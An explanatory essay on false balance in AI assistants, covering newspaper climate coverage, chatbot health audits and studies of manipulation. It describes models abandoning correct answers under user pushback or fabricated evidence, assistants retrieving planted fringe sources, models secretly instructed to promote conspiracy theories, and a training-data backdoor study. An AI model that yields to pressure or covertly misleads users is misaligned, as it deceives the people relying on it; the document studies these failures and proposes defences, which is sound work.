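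| Reporting that a fringe view exists | "Homeopaths believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Good trials have not found that their remedies work better than a placebo." | Not false balance: the reader learns how weak the support is |
| Arguing a side on request | A speech for a debating club, arguing that the Earth is flat | Not false balance: the user knows it is an exercise |
| False balance | "Homeopaths say their remedies work, and sceptics say they don't. The debate continues." | The two views look equally well supported |

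Whether an answer creates false balance depends on how strong readers think the support for each view is, which researchers can measure. Word counts are a poor substitute. An accurate answer about the Moon landings may devote most of its length to the hoax theory, because explaining why photographs from the Moon show no stars takes longer than stating that astronauts landed there. An answer can also mislead after nine paragraphs of evidence for one view if the tenth concludes that experts remain divided.

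The definition of false balance doesn't apply to pure questions of value, because evidence can't show that one side is better supported. Giving both sides of the euthanasia debate equal space is usually fair. But it would be false balance to give equal credence to two conflicting accounts of what a country's euthanasia law permits if only one matches its text.

### How newspapers covered climate change

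Criticism of false balance began with journalism. Reporters quote both sides partly out of fairness and partly as a substitute for checking technical claims, which they often lack the time or training to do.

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how presenting both sides affected coverage of global warming in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the 636 articles sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. Another 35% included both views but emphasised the human contribution. The rest split almost evenly between articles that covered only the human contribution and articles that mainly cast doubt on it.

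The 53% figure probably overstates the false balance in the early years. In 1990 the IPCC still considered it possible that natural variability explained the warming observed by then. An article that gave weight to this possibility was therefore closer to the science in 1990 than it would have been in 2002.

The study also measured how newspapers covered what to do about warming, and it criticized them for balancing views on that too. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) agrees that newspapers misrepresented the science but argues that the study conflates what the science says with what should be done. The objection is sound, because a reporter who quotes both supporters and opponents of a climate treaty is covering a real dispute. An assistant would repeat the study's mistake if it treated support for a policy as part of the scientific consensus.

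Newspapers have since improved. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. About 90% accurately represented the human contribution to climate change, according to CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado.

People who deny human-caused warming still appear in the news, but often for reasons other than balance. *Beyond false Balance* (2018) analysed 936 articles in Germany, India, Switzerland, the UK and the US and surveyed the journalists who wrote them. It concluded that the norm of balance was no longer the most powerful influence on climate coverage, and that journalists now interpret the claims they report. The number of times dissenters appear is therefore a poor measure of false balance, since a reporter may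 quote one to explain why the claim is wrong.

### What readers conclude from one comment on each side

One possible remedy for false balance is to tell readers how many experts hold each view. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether this works, mainly with questions of economic policy. All participants saw how many experts on a panel favoured each side, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side.

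The comments made readers see less difference between issues on which nearly all the experts agreed and issues on which they were split. People who read the comments saw less agreement overall and were less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. A dissenter's good argument is a reason to take the dissent more seriously, but it doesn't change how many experts agree, and the readers could see that number.

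Koehler's result is a problem for an assistant that writes "97% of climate scientists agree" and then gives each side a paragraph. The paragraphs are more vivid than the percentage, so readers may remember scientists as evenly divided.

In 2022, Megan Imundo and David Rapp tested a fuller remedy, a weight-of-evidence statement explaining that the evidence and most experts favour one position. People gave lower estimates of scientific agreement after reading arguments for and against human-caused climate change presented as equally valid, and the statement helped to counter this effect. Such a statement is worth including, but Koehler's experiments suggest that it may not fully undo the effect of presenting both sides evenly, so avoiding an even presentation is safer than correcting it afterwards. Neither set of experiments used chatbot answers, which people may read differently from expert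 comments or news articles.

Presenting both sides probably does the most harm to people who haven't made up their minds. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* reports that by April 2025, 63% of US adults had heard the claim that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism, but fewer than 5% considered it "definitely true". Most answered "probably true" or "probably false". An answer that presents the two sides as equal gives these people no reason to become more certain. Parents who endorsed false claims about vaccines were twice as likely to delay or skip vaccinations, although distrust of doctors could explain both the beliefs and the delays.

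### An audit of chatbots' health answers

Tiller and colleagues checked five chatbots for false balance and other faults in an audit that BMJ Open published in April 2026. In February 2025 they asked each chatbot (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that raters judged 49.6% of 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic. It defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. Raters considered accuracy and completeness, and paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

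The 49.6% also includes answers that were wrong or left out something important, so it is not a rate of false balance. An answer could have several faults.

Tiller and colleagues asked chatbots which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for treating cancer, and the answers show what the raters meant by false balance. Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments* reports that the chatbots warned that alternatives were unproven but gave acupuncture, herbal medicine and "cancer-fighting diets" the same consideration as chemotherapy. Some chatbots directed users to clinics that offered such treatments, according to HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice*.

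The warning makes these answers better than a plain recommendation, but listing the treatments still makes them look like options. A better answer would begin by saying that when doctors recommend chemotherapy, no alternative therapy is known to work better. It could then explain that some people use acupuncture to relieve nausea during chemotherapy, which is different from using it to treat the cancer.

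The format of the answers may have contributed. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and prompts with a fixed set of possible replies produced the other nine. Lists tend to give every item the same prominence, which encourages false balance. But open-ended answers also contain more claims that could be wrong, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the list format.

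*Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* (McNeil, 2026) reports that chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where about one in four answers were problematic, compared with two in three on the other subjects. The relatively good result on vaccines is encouraging because they are among the best-known subjects of false balance, though models tend to do best on famous myths.

Most differences between chatbots were not statistically significant. BMJ Group said in its release that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, but this must be the total for both grades of problem. The paper's statistical test implies that Grok gave about 15 highly problematic answers, compared with the 10 expected if all five chatbots were equally good.

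### How well does the audit describe current assistants?

The audit tested free versions of chatbots that are now nearly two years old, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in April that companies had already updated many of them. Tiller and colleagues also worded their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. Tiller defended the approach to NBC News, saying that someone who already believes in raw milk will word a search accordingly. Many people do ask leading questions, but fewer than half of those questions are about the benefits of discredited treatments, so the 49.6% shouldn't be read as the chance of getting a bad answer to an ordinary health question.

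Newer audits with ordinary questions mostly report fewer errors:

- *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, from August 2026, compared 276 answers for people with diabetes with an international guideline. It found that 77% fully followed the guideline, 12% partly followed it, and 11% conflicted with it or were unsafe.
- *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, from November 2026, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave four each, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. None of the advice was potentially harmful.

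These subjects attract much less misinformation than stem cells or nutrition, so the lower error rates don't prove that chatbots have improved. Chatbots still seem to handle questions about stem cells poorly. In a study from November 2026, researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, for which some private clinics sell stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). An assistant creates false balance if it lists a clinic's claims beside a medical review without explaining that the clinic sells the treatment.

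Researchers could learn more by scoring balance separately from other qualities. *Evaluation of the performance of large language models* (May 2026) did this with answers about multiple sclerosis.

| Chatbot | Balance and impartiality | Indication of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Partially | Yes |
| Copilot | Yes | Partially |
| Gemini | Yes | Yes |
| Grok | Partially | Yes |

ChatGPT and Grok did better at indicating uncertainty than at balance, while Copilot did the reverse, so an assistant that does well on one may not do as well on the other. A "yes" for balance is ambiguous, because an answer can sound impartial and still give a weak treatment too much weight.

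### False certainty on questions nobody argues about

False balance can occur only when a question has at least two sides. Many everyday health questions, such as whether magnesium improves sleep or whether to take a probiotic after antibiotics, have little public argument or good evidence about them. McNeil argues that assistants mislead most on questions like these because they give confident answers that nobody else sees or challenges.

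McNeil attributes this partly to models learning from popular claims as well as proven ones. Models can compare studies when they search for them, so McNeil goes too far in claiming that language models cannot weigh evidence at all. McNeil founded Metafact, a company that offers expert reviews of health claims, and so has an interest in the argument.

The BMJ Open audit supports this argument less than it seems to. The chatbots sounded confident throughout and declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts. Both refusals came from Meta AI. But every question had a clear answer based on evidence, so replying "nobody knows" would usually have been a mistake. The audit shows that chatbots can be confidently wrong about established findings, but it didn't test whether they recognise open questions. A separate study of diagnosis, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, comes closer to testing this.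 It concluded that clinicians keep several possible diagnoses open while language models "collapse prematurely into single answers".

Some assistants also have the opposite habit, as in the preventive-care test where nearly all the answers equivocated. A developer who tries to fix one fault by changing the overall tone will probably make the other worse. Telling a model to be more direct would help with vaccines but could turn the three small migraine trials into a firm recommendation. Telling it to include more perspectives could make it write "some doctors say the supplement doesn't work", which invents a dispute when there is only a lack of research. The model needs to describe how much evidence there is about the supplement and which way the evidence points on vaccines.

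### Do models give balanced answers to the right questions?

In *Confirming Our Biases*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) recorded how often models declined to take a side. They gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics and repeated each prompt ten times. They ran three of the models at two levels of reasoning, for 14,400 answers in total. Each prompt stated a belief, such as that abortion is totally justified, and asked a question about it. Answers that were neither yes nor no counted as balanced, including refusals.

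Between 0% and 11% of answers were balanced, depending on the topic, model and reasoning level, and these were mainly about abortion and LGBT rights. The prompts told the models to "Answer Yes or No" and explain briefly, so a model could only give a balanced answer by ignoring the instruction. The low rates show that models usually follow such an instruction, but they don't measure how often the same models would present both sides if asked an open question.

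The topics on which the models declined to answer yes or no are more revealing. Declining makes sense for abortion, a question of values on which informed people disagree. Whether the French Revolution harmed society overall is just as hard to answer in one word, but the models mostly did so. The LGBT prompts asked whether LGBT people should have equal rights in all areas of life, which many people would regard as a basic question of human rights with a clear answer. The models' caution therefore seems to depend more on how politically sensitive a topic is than on how contested the claim is. Adas and colleagues suggest that developers may have hard-coded this caution, but their experiment didn't test where it came from.

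Their classification of topics has a similar problem. They put the cause of climate change, which is a settled factual question, under "opinion-based topics" with abortion and free speech.

A better test would drop the yes-or-no instruction and report the rate of balanced answers separately for settled, contested and value questions. With a single overall rate, a model that gave balanced answers only to settled questions could score the same as one that gave them only to contested questions.

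### One answer written three ways

Suppose someone asks an assistant what is causing recent global warming. A one-sided answer might be:

> Humans are. The science is closed, and anyone who claims otherwise is ignoring it.

An answer that gives equal weight might be:

> Some scientists attribute the warming to greenhouse gases from human activity, while others attribute it to the Sun and natural cycles. Both sides point to evidence, and the debate continues.

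A proportional answer might be:

> Humans are causing global warming, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. A few scientists have argued that the Sun explains the warming, but satellites have measured its output since 1978 and found no increase that could account for it. A brighter Sun would also warm the stratosphere, the layer above our weather, but the stratosphere has cooled. Scientists are less sure how much further warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause.

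The one-sided answer is right about the cause and short enough for someone who only wants the conclusion. But it gives no reasons, so a reader who has heard the argument about the Sun has to decide whether to trust the assistant or the other source. It is also insulting to anyone who has doubts. The equal answer is polite but badly misrepresents the state of the science. The proportional answer spends one clause on the minority view and two on the evidence against it, then identifies what is still uncertain.

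A serious objection to proportional weight is that minority views are sometimes right. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people who silence an opinion may be suppressing the truth, and that even a false opinion helps others understand why the accepted one is true. If every assistant gives an unpopular theory only one sentence, the theory may never attract the researchers who could prove it.

The objection applies most strongly to the one-sided answer, which leaves out the dissenting view and treats holding it as a fault. If that view were correct, a reader would have no way to find out from the answer.

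Giving both sides equal weight is a poor way to protect dissenters. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 fringe theories eventually prove right. Presenting each theory as an even match for the accepted view would mislead readers about the other 990. It also wouldn't help the 10 stand out, because promising and hopeless theories would get the same treatment.

A proportional answer can help a good minority theory if the assistant weighs evidence as well as acceptance. In 1984 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported that year that they had found bacteria in nearly all the ulcer patients they examined. A proportional answer at the time might have been:

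> Most doctors attribute ulcers to excess acid, often made worse by stress. Two Australian researchers have found bacteria in nearly all the ulcer patients they examined. If bacteria are the cause, killing them should stop ulcers from coming back, which a trial could test.

Marshall and Warren get more than half of this answer despite having few supporters, because their evidence was new and testable. Later trials found that curing the infection prevented most ulcers from returning, and a US expert panel recommended antibiotics in 1994. An assistant that went only by the number of doctors on each side would have given the theory a brief mention, or none. So the objection does apply to proportional weight if "proportional" means counting supporters.

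The objection still partly holds when the assistant considers the evidence, because the assistant may misjudge a new theory. It can limit the damage by giving the dissenters' main reason and saying what result would change specialists' minds. Proportional weight is a rule for answering general questions, so it doesn't justify refusing a user who wants the best argument for the Sun.

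## How is an assistant's balance exploited?

Some false balance is deliberate. From the 1950s, as studies began to show that smoking causes lung cancer, American tobacco companies paid for research into other possible causes, publicised the few scientists who doubted the link and kept calling for more studies. Smokers and politicians who thought the question was open had a reason to wait, so the companies didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe. An executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product." In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced this tactic, and some of the same scientists, through later disputes over acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

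Reporters who quoted both sides made the tactic easier, and an assistant that tries to be fair may do the same. Users can argue with it until it concedes, outsiders can publish material for it to find, and whoever writes its instructions can tell it what to say.

### Arguing with the assistant

A user can put pressure on an assistant by asking a loaded question. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of someone who has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. In the bad reply, the assistant mentions "various theories" and calls the picture "complex and still debated". This accepts the premise and makes a settled question sound contested, even though the assistant never claims that vaccines cause autism.

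An assistant may also adapt its answers to what it guesses about the user. Researchers for the campaign group Global Witness posed as people with different outlooks and asked chatbots about the climate. Grok gave false information and conspiracy theories that fitted the user's apparent beliefs, according to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025).

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a test of how AI models respond to open disagreement. They challenged climate answers that 15 leading models had got right, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some agreed that carbon dioxide isn't the main cause of global warming (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points (Heath, *AI models are easy to pressure into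 giving false climate information*, 2026).

The models still kept roughly six in ten of their correct answers. They had answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly, according to Kitson (2026) in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, so a fall of 31 to 35 points would leave them right 55–59% of the time.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, after the user wrote something like "I don't think that's right" without offering any evidence.

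*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) had reported a much more reassuring result in July. Cheon put questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution to three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). The simulated user was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Across 135,000 single-turn answers, none of the models resorted to false balance.

An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 and found almost no false balance at any level of scepticism. Cheon also counted assertive phrases to look for smaller changes. On climate questions, Llama used them nearly three times as often with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones. Qwen's use rose somewhat, and Mistral's hardly changed.

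The models did less well in a smaller test with five turns of increasing scepticism about the climate. Llama's average score for assertiveness barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its score for stating facts fell by 0.38 and its score for correcting myths rose by 0.50. Qwen's overall score fell by 0.22 and Mistral's rose by 0.17. Cheon used few questions in this test and doesn't treat the sizes of these changes as precise.

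Llama also showed a weakness in a single turn, correcting vaccine myths less assertively when the user was strongly sceptical. It corrected climate myths more assertively with such users, so a developer who tested it only on climate questions would have missed this weakness.

### Why did the two studies get different results?

UNESCO and UCL tested leading models and Cheon tested small ones, but that probably doesn't explain why their results differ. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) put 19 models under pressure, including Cheon's three, which did very badly.

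Koneru and colleagues took 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, which gives each claim a confidence rating of low, medium, high or very high, and asked models to choose the right rating. In some versions of the task the user insisted on a wrong rating, in others the user questioned the right one, and in others the user said that leading climate scientists preferred the wrong one.

When the user cited scientists, Mistral's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.3% and Qwen's from 50.5% to 7.4%. Guessing would have given 25%, so both models must have been adopting the user's answer. Llama's accuracy fell only from 31.8% to 28.3% when the user cited scientists, but it fell to 14.7% when the user asked whether the model was sure.

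These models were poor at the task even without pressure, since always answering "high" would have been right 53.9% of the time. A model that is mostly guessing has little basis for keeping its answer when a confident user disagrees. The same models held firm in Cheon's test, probably in part because the human cause of global warming is among the most repeated facts in their training text.

| | UNESCO and UCL | Cheon | Koneru and colleagues |
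|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 leading models | 3 small open models | 19 open models, small to medium-sized |
| What the user does | Rejects a right answer, claims expertise, then invents evidence | Expresses doubt while asking the question | Insists on a wrong rating, questions the right one or cites experts |
| Turns | Several | One, with a smaller test of five | One |
| What counts as giving way | The answer becomes wrong | The wording becomes less assertive or more "balanced" | The model picks a wrong rating |
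| Result | Accuracy fell by 31–35 points | No retreat in one turn, mixed results over five | Large falls in many models |

The kind of pressure and what each study measured therefore seem to matter more than the size of the model. In Cheon's single-turn test, the user voiced doubt before the model had answered, so the model never had to defend an answer. Cheon mainly measured how firmly the models worded their answers, while the other two studies measured whether the answers were right.

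Cheon's analysis of the models' internal states suggests why Mistral seemed steady in one test but collapsed in another. Cheon used a simple classifier to predict from those states whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. It was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral, where guessing would give 50%. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed robust because it barely detected the user's doubt. The published margins of error imply only about 50 examples per model, so this conclusion is tentative, but it fits Mistral's collapse when Koneru and colleagues made the pressure explicit.

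### Planting sources

Someone who can influence what an assistant reads can make a settled claim look open without talking to the assistant. Collins and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in their April 2026 paper. They built two custom versions of ChatGPT and gave each one ten papers from viXra, a website that hosts scientific papers outside the mainstream. One set was about gravitational waves and the other about the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and the model didn't have to be retrained.

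Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT got between 6 and 10, while the altered versions got between 0 and 2. When asked whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, ordinary ChatGPT correctly answered that nobody has explained it yet. An altered version answered yes and listed ten explanations, including knots in spacetime, the golden ratio and the packing of spheres, which it attributed to "the literature". A physicist would take ten unrelated derivations of the same number as a sign that none is established, but the assistant presented them as if they supported one another.

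On gravitational waves, the altered version accepted that detectors had recorded real signals but denied that these were ripples in spacetime. This replaced a settled claim with a fringe one, whereas on the other subject it had presented an unknown claim as settled. It did not present a balanced debate on either subject.

The experiment doesn't show that fringe papers alone would have this effect. Collins and colleagues also instructed the assistants to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. They didn't test the papers without those instructions. An ordinary assistant that found the same papers through a search would also find textbooks.

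In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was trying to influence ordinary chatbots by publishing false stories in large volume for them to pick up. The network had about 150 websites and few human readers. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the stories and found that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They checked 416 answers from four chatbots. Only 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. They argued that chatbots cite these sites mainly when reliable outlets haven't covered a story and a search finds little else.

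The two sets of figures differ partly because NewsGuard included leading prompts and prompts that a propagandist might write, which make chatbots more likely to repeat false claims. The explanations are compatible, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps in reliable coverage whether or not it aims for them. To separate them, researchers could compare how often chatbots repeat false stories that reliable outlets have debunked and similar stories that those outlets have ignored. If chatbots repeated only the ignored stories, the best remedy would be more coverage from reliable outlets rather than longer lists of blocked sites.

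If gaps matter most, it should be hard to plant doubt about whether vaccines cause autism, because many good sources cover the question. A new rumour about a single vaccine batch would be much easier to spread. Gaps are probably also wider in languages with less text online. In the UNESCO and UCL report, models' accuracy on climate questions averaged 88.6% in English but 78.3% in Swahili.

Planting documents in training data could have a longer-lasting effect than planting them in search results. Collins and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 documents compromised models of several sizes. But in that experiment, the models learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much easier to achieve than getting a model to reject a fact that thousands of pages support.

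### Writing the instructions

The most direct way to exploit an assistant's balance is to tell it what to argue. A business that builds a product on a model can do this through instructions that its users normally can't see. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such instructions in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

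Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model secretly instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
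|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models were about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one, except when GPT-4o had to be accurate. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, because standard GPT-4o followed the instruction to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

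Very large changes of mind were less common towards the theory than away from it. In the first experiment, 7% of people moved at least 40 points towards the theory, while 16% moved that far away from it. The model that argued for a theory mostly persuaded people that it might be true, which is enough to manufacture doubt. Participants also rated this model as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against the theory, so a developer couldn't rely on user complaints to reveal that a model was misleading people.

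The instruction to be accurate cut the increase in belief in conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, without significantly weakening the arguments against them. The share of false claims among the model's arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In 14.8% of these conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still increased belief, but by 64% as much as the standard model had. These figures imply that weaker arguments and failures to comply each account for about half of the reduction.

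The remaining effect came largely from true statements. A model could tell a worried parent that the CDC says studies haven't ruled out a link between vaccines and autism, that the US government compensates people for vaccine injuries, and that autism diagnoses have risen for decades. Each statement is true and would pass a fact-check on its own. But together they suggest a link that dozens of studies have not found, and they leave out that the court responsible for compensation rejected the test cases on autism.

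Unlike the other models in the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly resisted when told to promote a conspiracy theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Newer models have replaced all four models tested, so these results don't describe current assistants, but they show that a developer can build in resistance to such instructions.

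An accuracy prompt protects users only if the person writing the instructions wants to protect them, and a propagandist would leave it out. A model with built-in resistance to misleading users should still write a speech for a debating club, but in the experiment the model's task was to mislead someone who didn't know about its instructions.

Costello and colleagues also found that when a second conversation corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, belief in the theory fell below where it had started. People who use a misleading assistant at home won't normally get such a correction. The participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, so the experiments don't show how far a model could move someone with a firm opinion.

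### Requiring new evidence

The simplest defence against pressure is for the assistant to change a claim's status only when it learns something new about the evidence. A user's disagreement is some evidence that the answer is wrong, but it should matter less the stronger the original case for the answer was.

Suppose users object to 30% of an assistant's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. An objection then divides the odds that the answer is right by six. If the assistant was justifiably 99.9% sure, the odds fall from 999 to 1 to about 167 to 1, and it should still be 99.4% sure. If it was only 60% sure, its confidence should fall to 20%. So the assistant should reconsider an obscure date when a user objects, but not whether vaccines cause autism. A repeated objection from the same user adds almost no evidence, because someone who objected once will usually object again.

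An assistant can partly learn to distinguish a user's assumptions from evidence. *SWAY* (2026) tested a prompt that has the model reason before it answers. With Claude Sonnet, the prompt nearly eliminated the influence of the user's assumptions, while the model still moved towards whichever side the supplied evidence supported. But the test used debatable questions, and fabricated evidence like that in the UNESCO and UCL test could also sway a model that updates on any evidence a user supplies. An assistant with search should therefore look up a study that a user cites before revising its answer, and say so if it can't find the study.

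The assistant also has to judge what the evidence supports, which is harder than recalling a textbook fact. When UNESCO and UCL gave models a piece of evidence and asked whether it supported or contradicted a scientific claim, the best models were right only 71–77% of the time.

Giving a model good evidence in advance helps, but not reliably. In the tests by Koneru and colleagues, a summary of the evidence raised Mistral's accuracy from 4.3% to 38.1% when the user cited scientists. Adding the authors' account of research gaps and their explanation of the rating raised it to 58.6%. That explanation normally used the language of the ratings, so it nearly gave the answer, but the model was still wrong about four times in ten.

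Adding only the research gaps made some models, especially those in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, more likely to give in. A user can exploit an honest statement of uncertainty by treating it as doubt about the whole claim. Assistants can make this harder by tying each doubt to a specific point, such as by saying that scientists are unsure how much more warming to expect but sure that humans are causing it.

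*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 to separate pressure from evidence. On factual questions in which the user mentioned an authority, the model kept its position 97.8% of the time, up from 96.1%. The gain was small because the model already did well on the test. In one of the paper's examples of pressure towards false certainty, a user's physics teacher has called it a well-established law that hot water freezes faster than cold. The honest reply is that the effect is contested. The rule of yielding to evidence but not to pressure should apply to contested claims as well as settled ones.

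The rule would make an assistant stubborn if taken too far. If a user mentions October's report on superconductivity, an assistant that hasn't seen it should search for it rather than defend its old answer.

### Weighting sources

To resist planted sources, an assistant can give more weight to sources with a record of accuracy and count copies as one source, even if 150 sites in one network carry the same story. This would help against a network that relies on volume, but less against one that has a different model rewrite each story so that the copies look independent.

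Weighting sources also gives power to whoever sets the weights. A fixed list that put government agencies at the top would have led an assistant to repeat the CDC's changed page on vaccines, and one that excluded everything outside major journals could hide a sound new result. An assistant can reduce this risk by weighting the methods and data behind a claim as well as the publisher's reputation.

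When only unfamiliar sites cover a story, the assistant has no better source to give more weight. It should then say that it found no independent confirmation, which is more accurate than repeating the story or calling it false.

Weighting wouldn't have helped the assistants that Collins and colleagues built, because those assistants had only ten papers to draw on and instructions to trust them. Users would have needed to know where the answers came from. A company that hosts custom assistants could require each one to list its source documents and could forbid instructions that hide them.

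### Testing over many turns

Cheon's results show that a developer who tests only single questions will miss much of the problem. The UNESCO and UCL figures suggest that adding one challenge would reveal most of it, since about eight in ten of the changed answers changed after the first challenge. Longer conversations are still worth testing to catch the remaining fifth and gradual changes in wording.

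These tests should report results separately for facts, myths and subjects, because the average for Llama hid a loss of firmness on facts. They should also record two kinds of failure: misstating a claim's status, as when an assistant moves from "humans are causing global warming" to "scientists disagree", and adopting a falsehood, as when it moves to "humans are not causing it". A test that checks only for false statements might miss the first kind.

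A test also needs conversations in which the user is right. Otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score, even though it would ignore a doctor who pointed out a real error.
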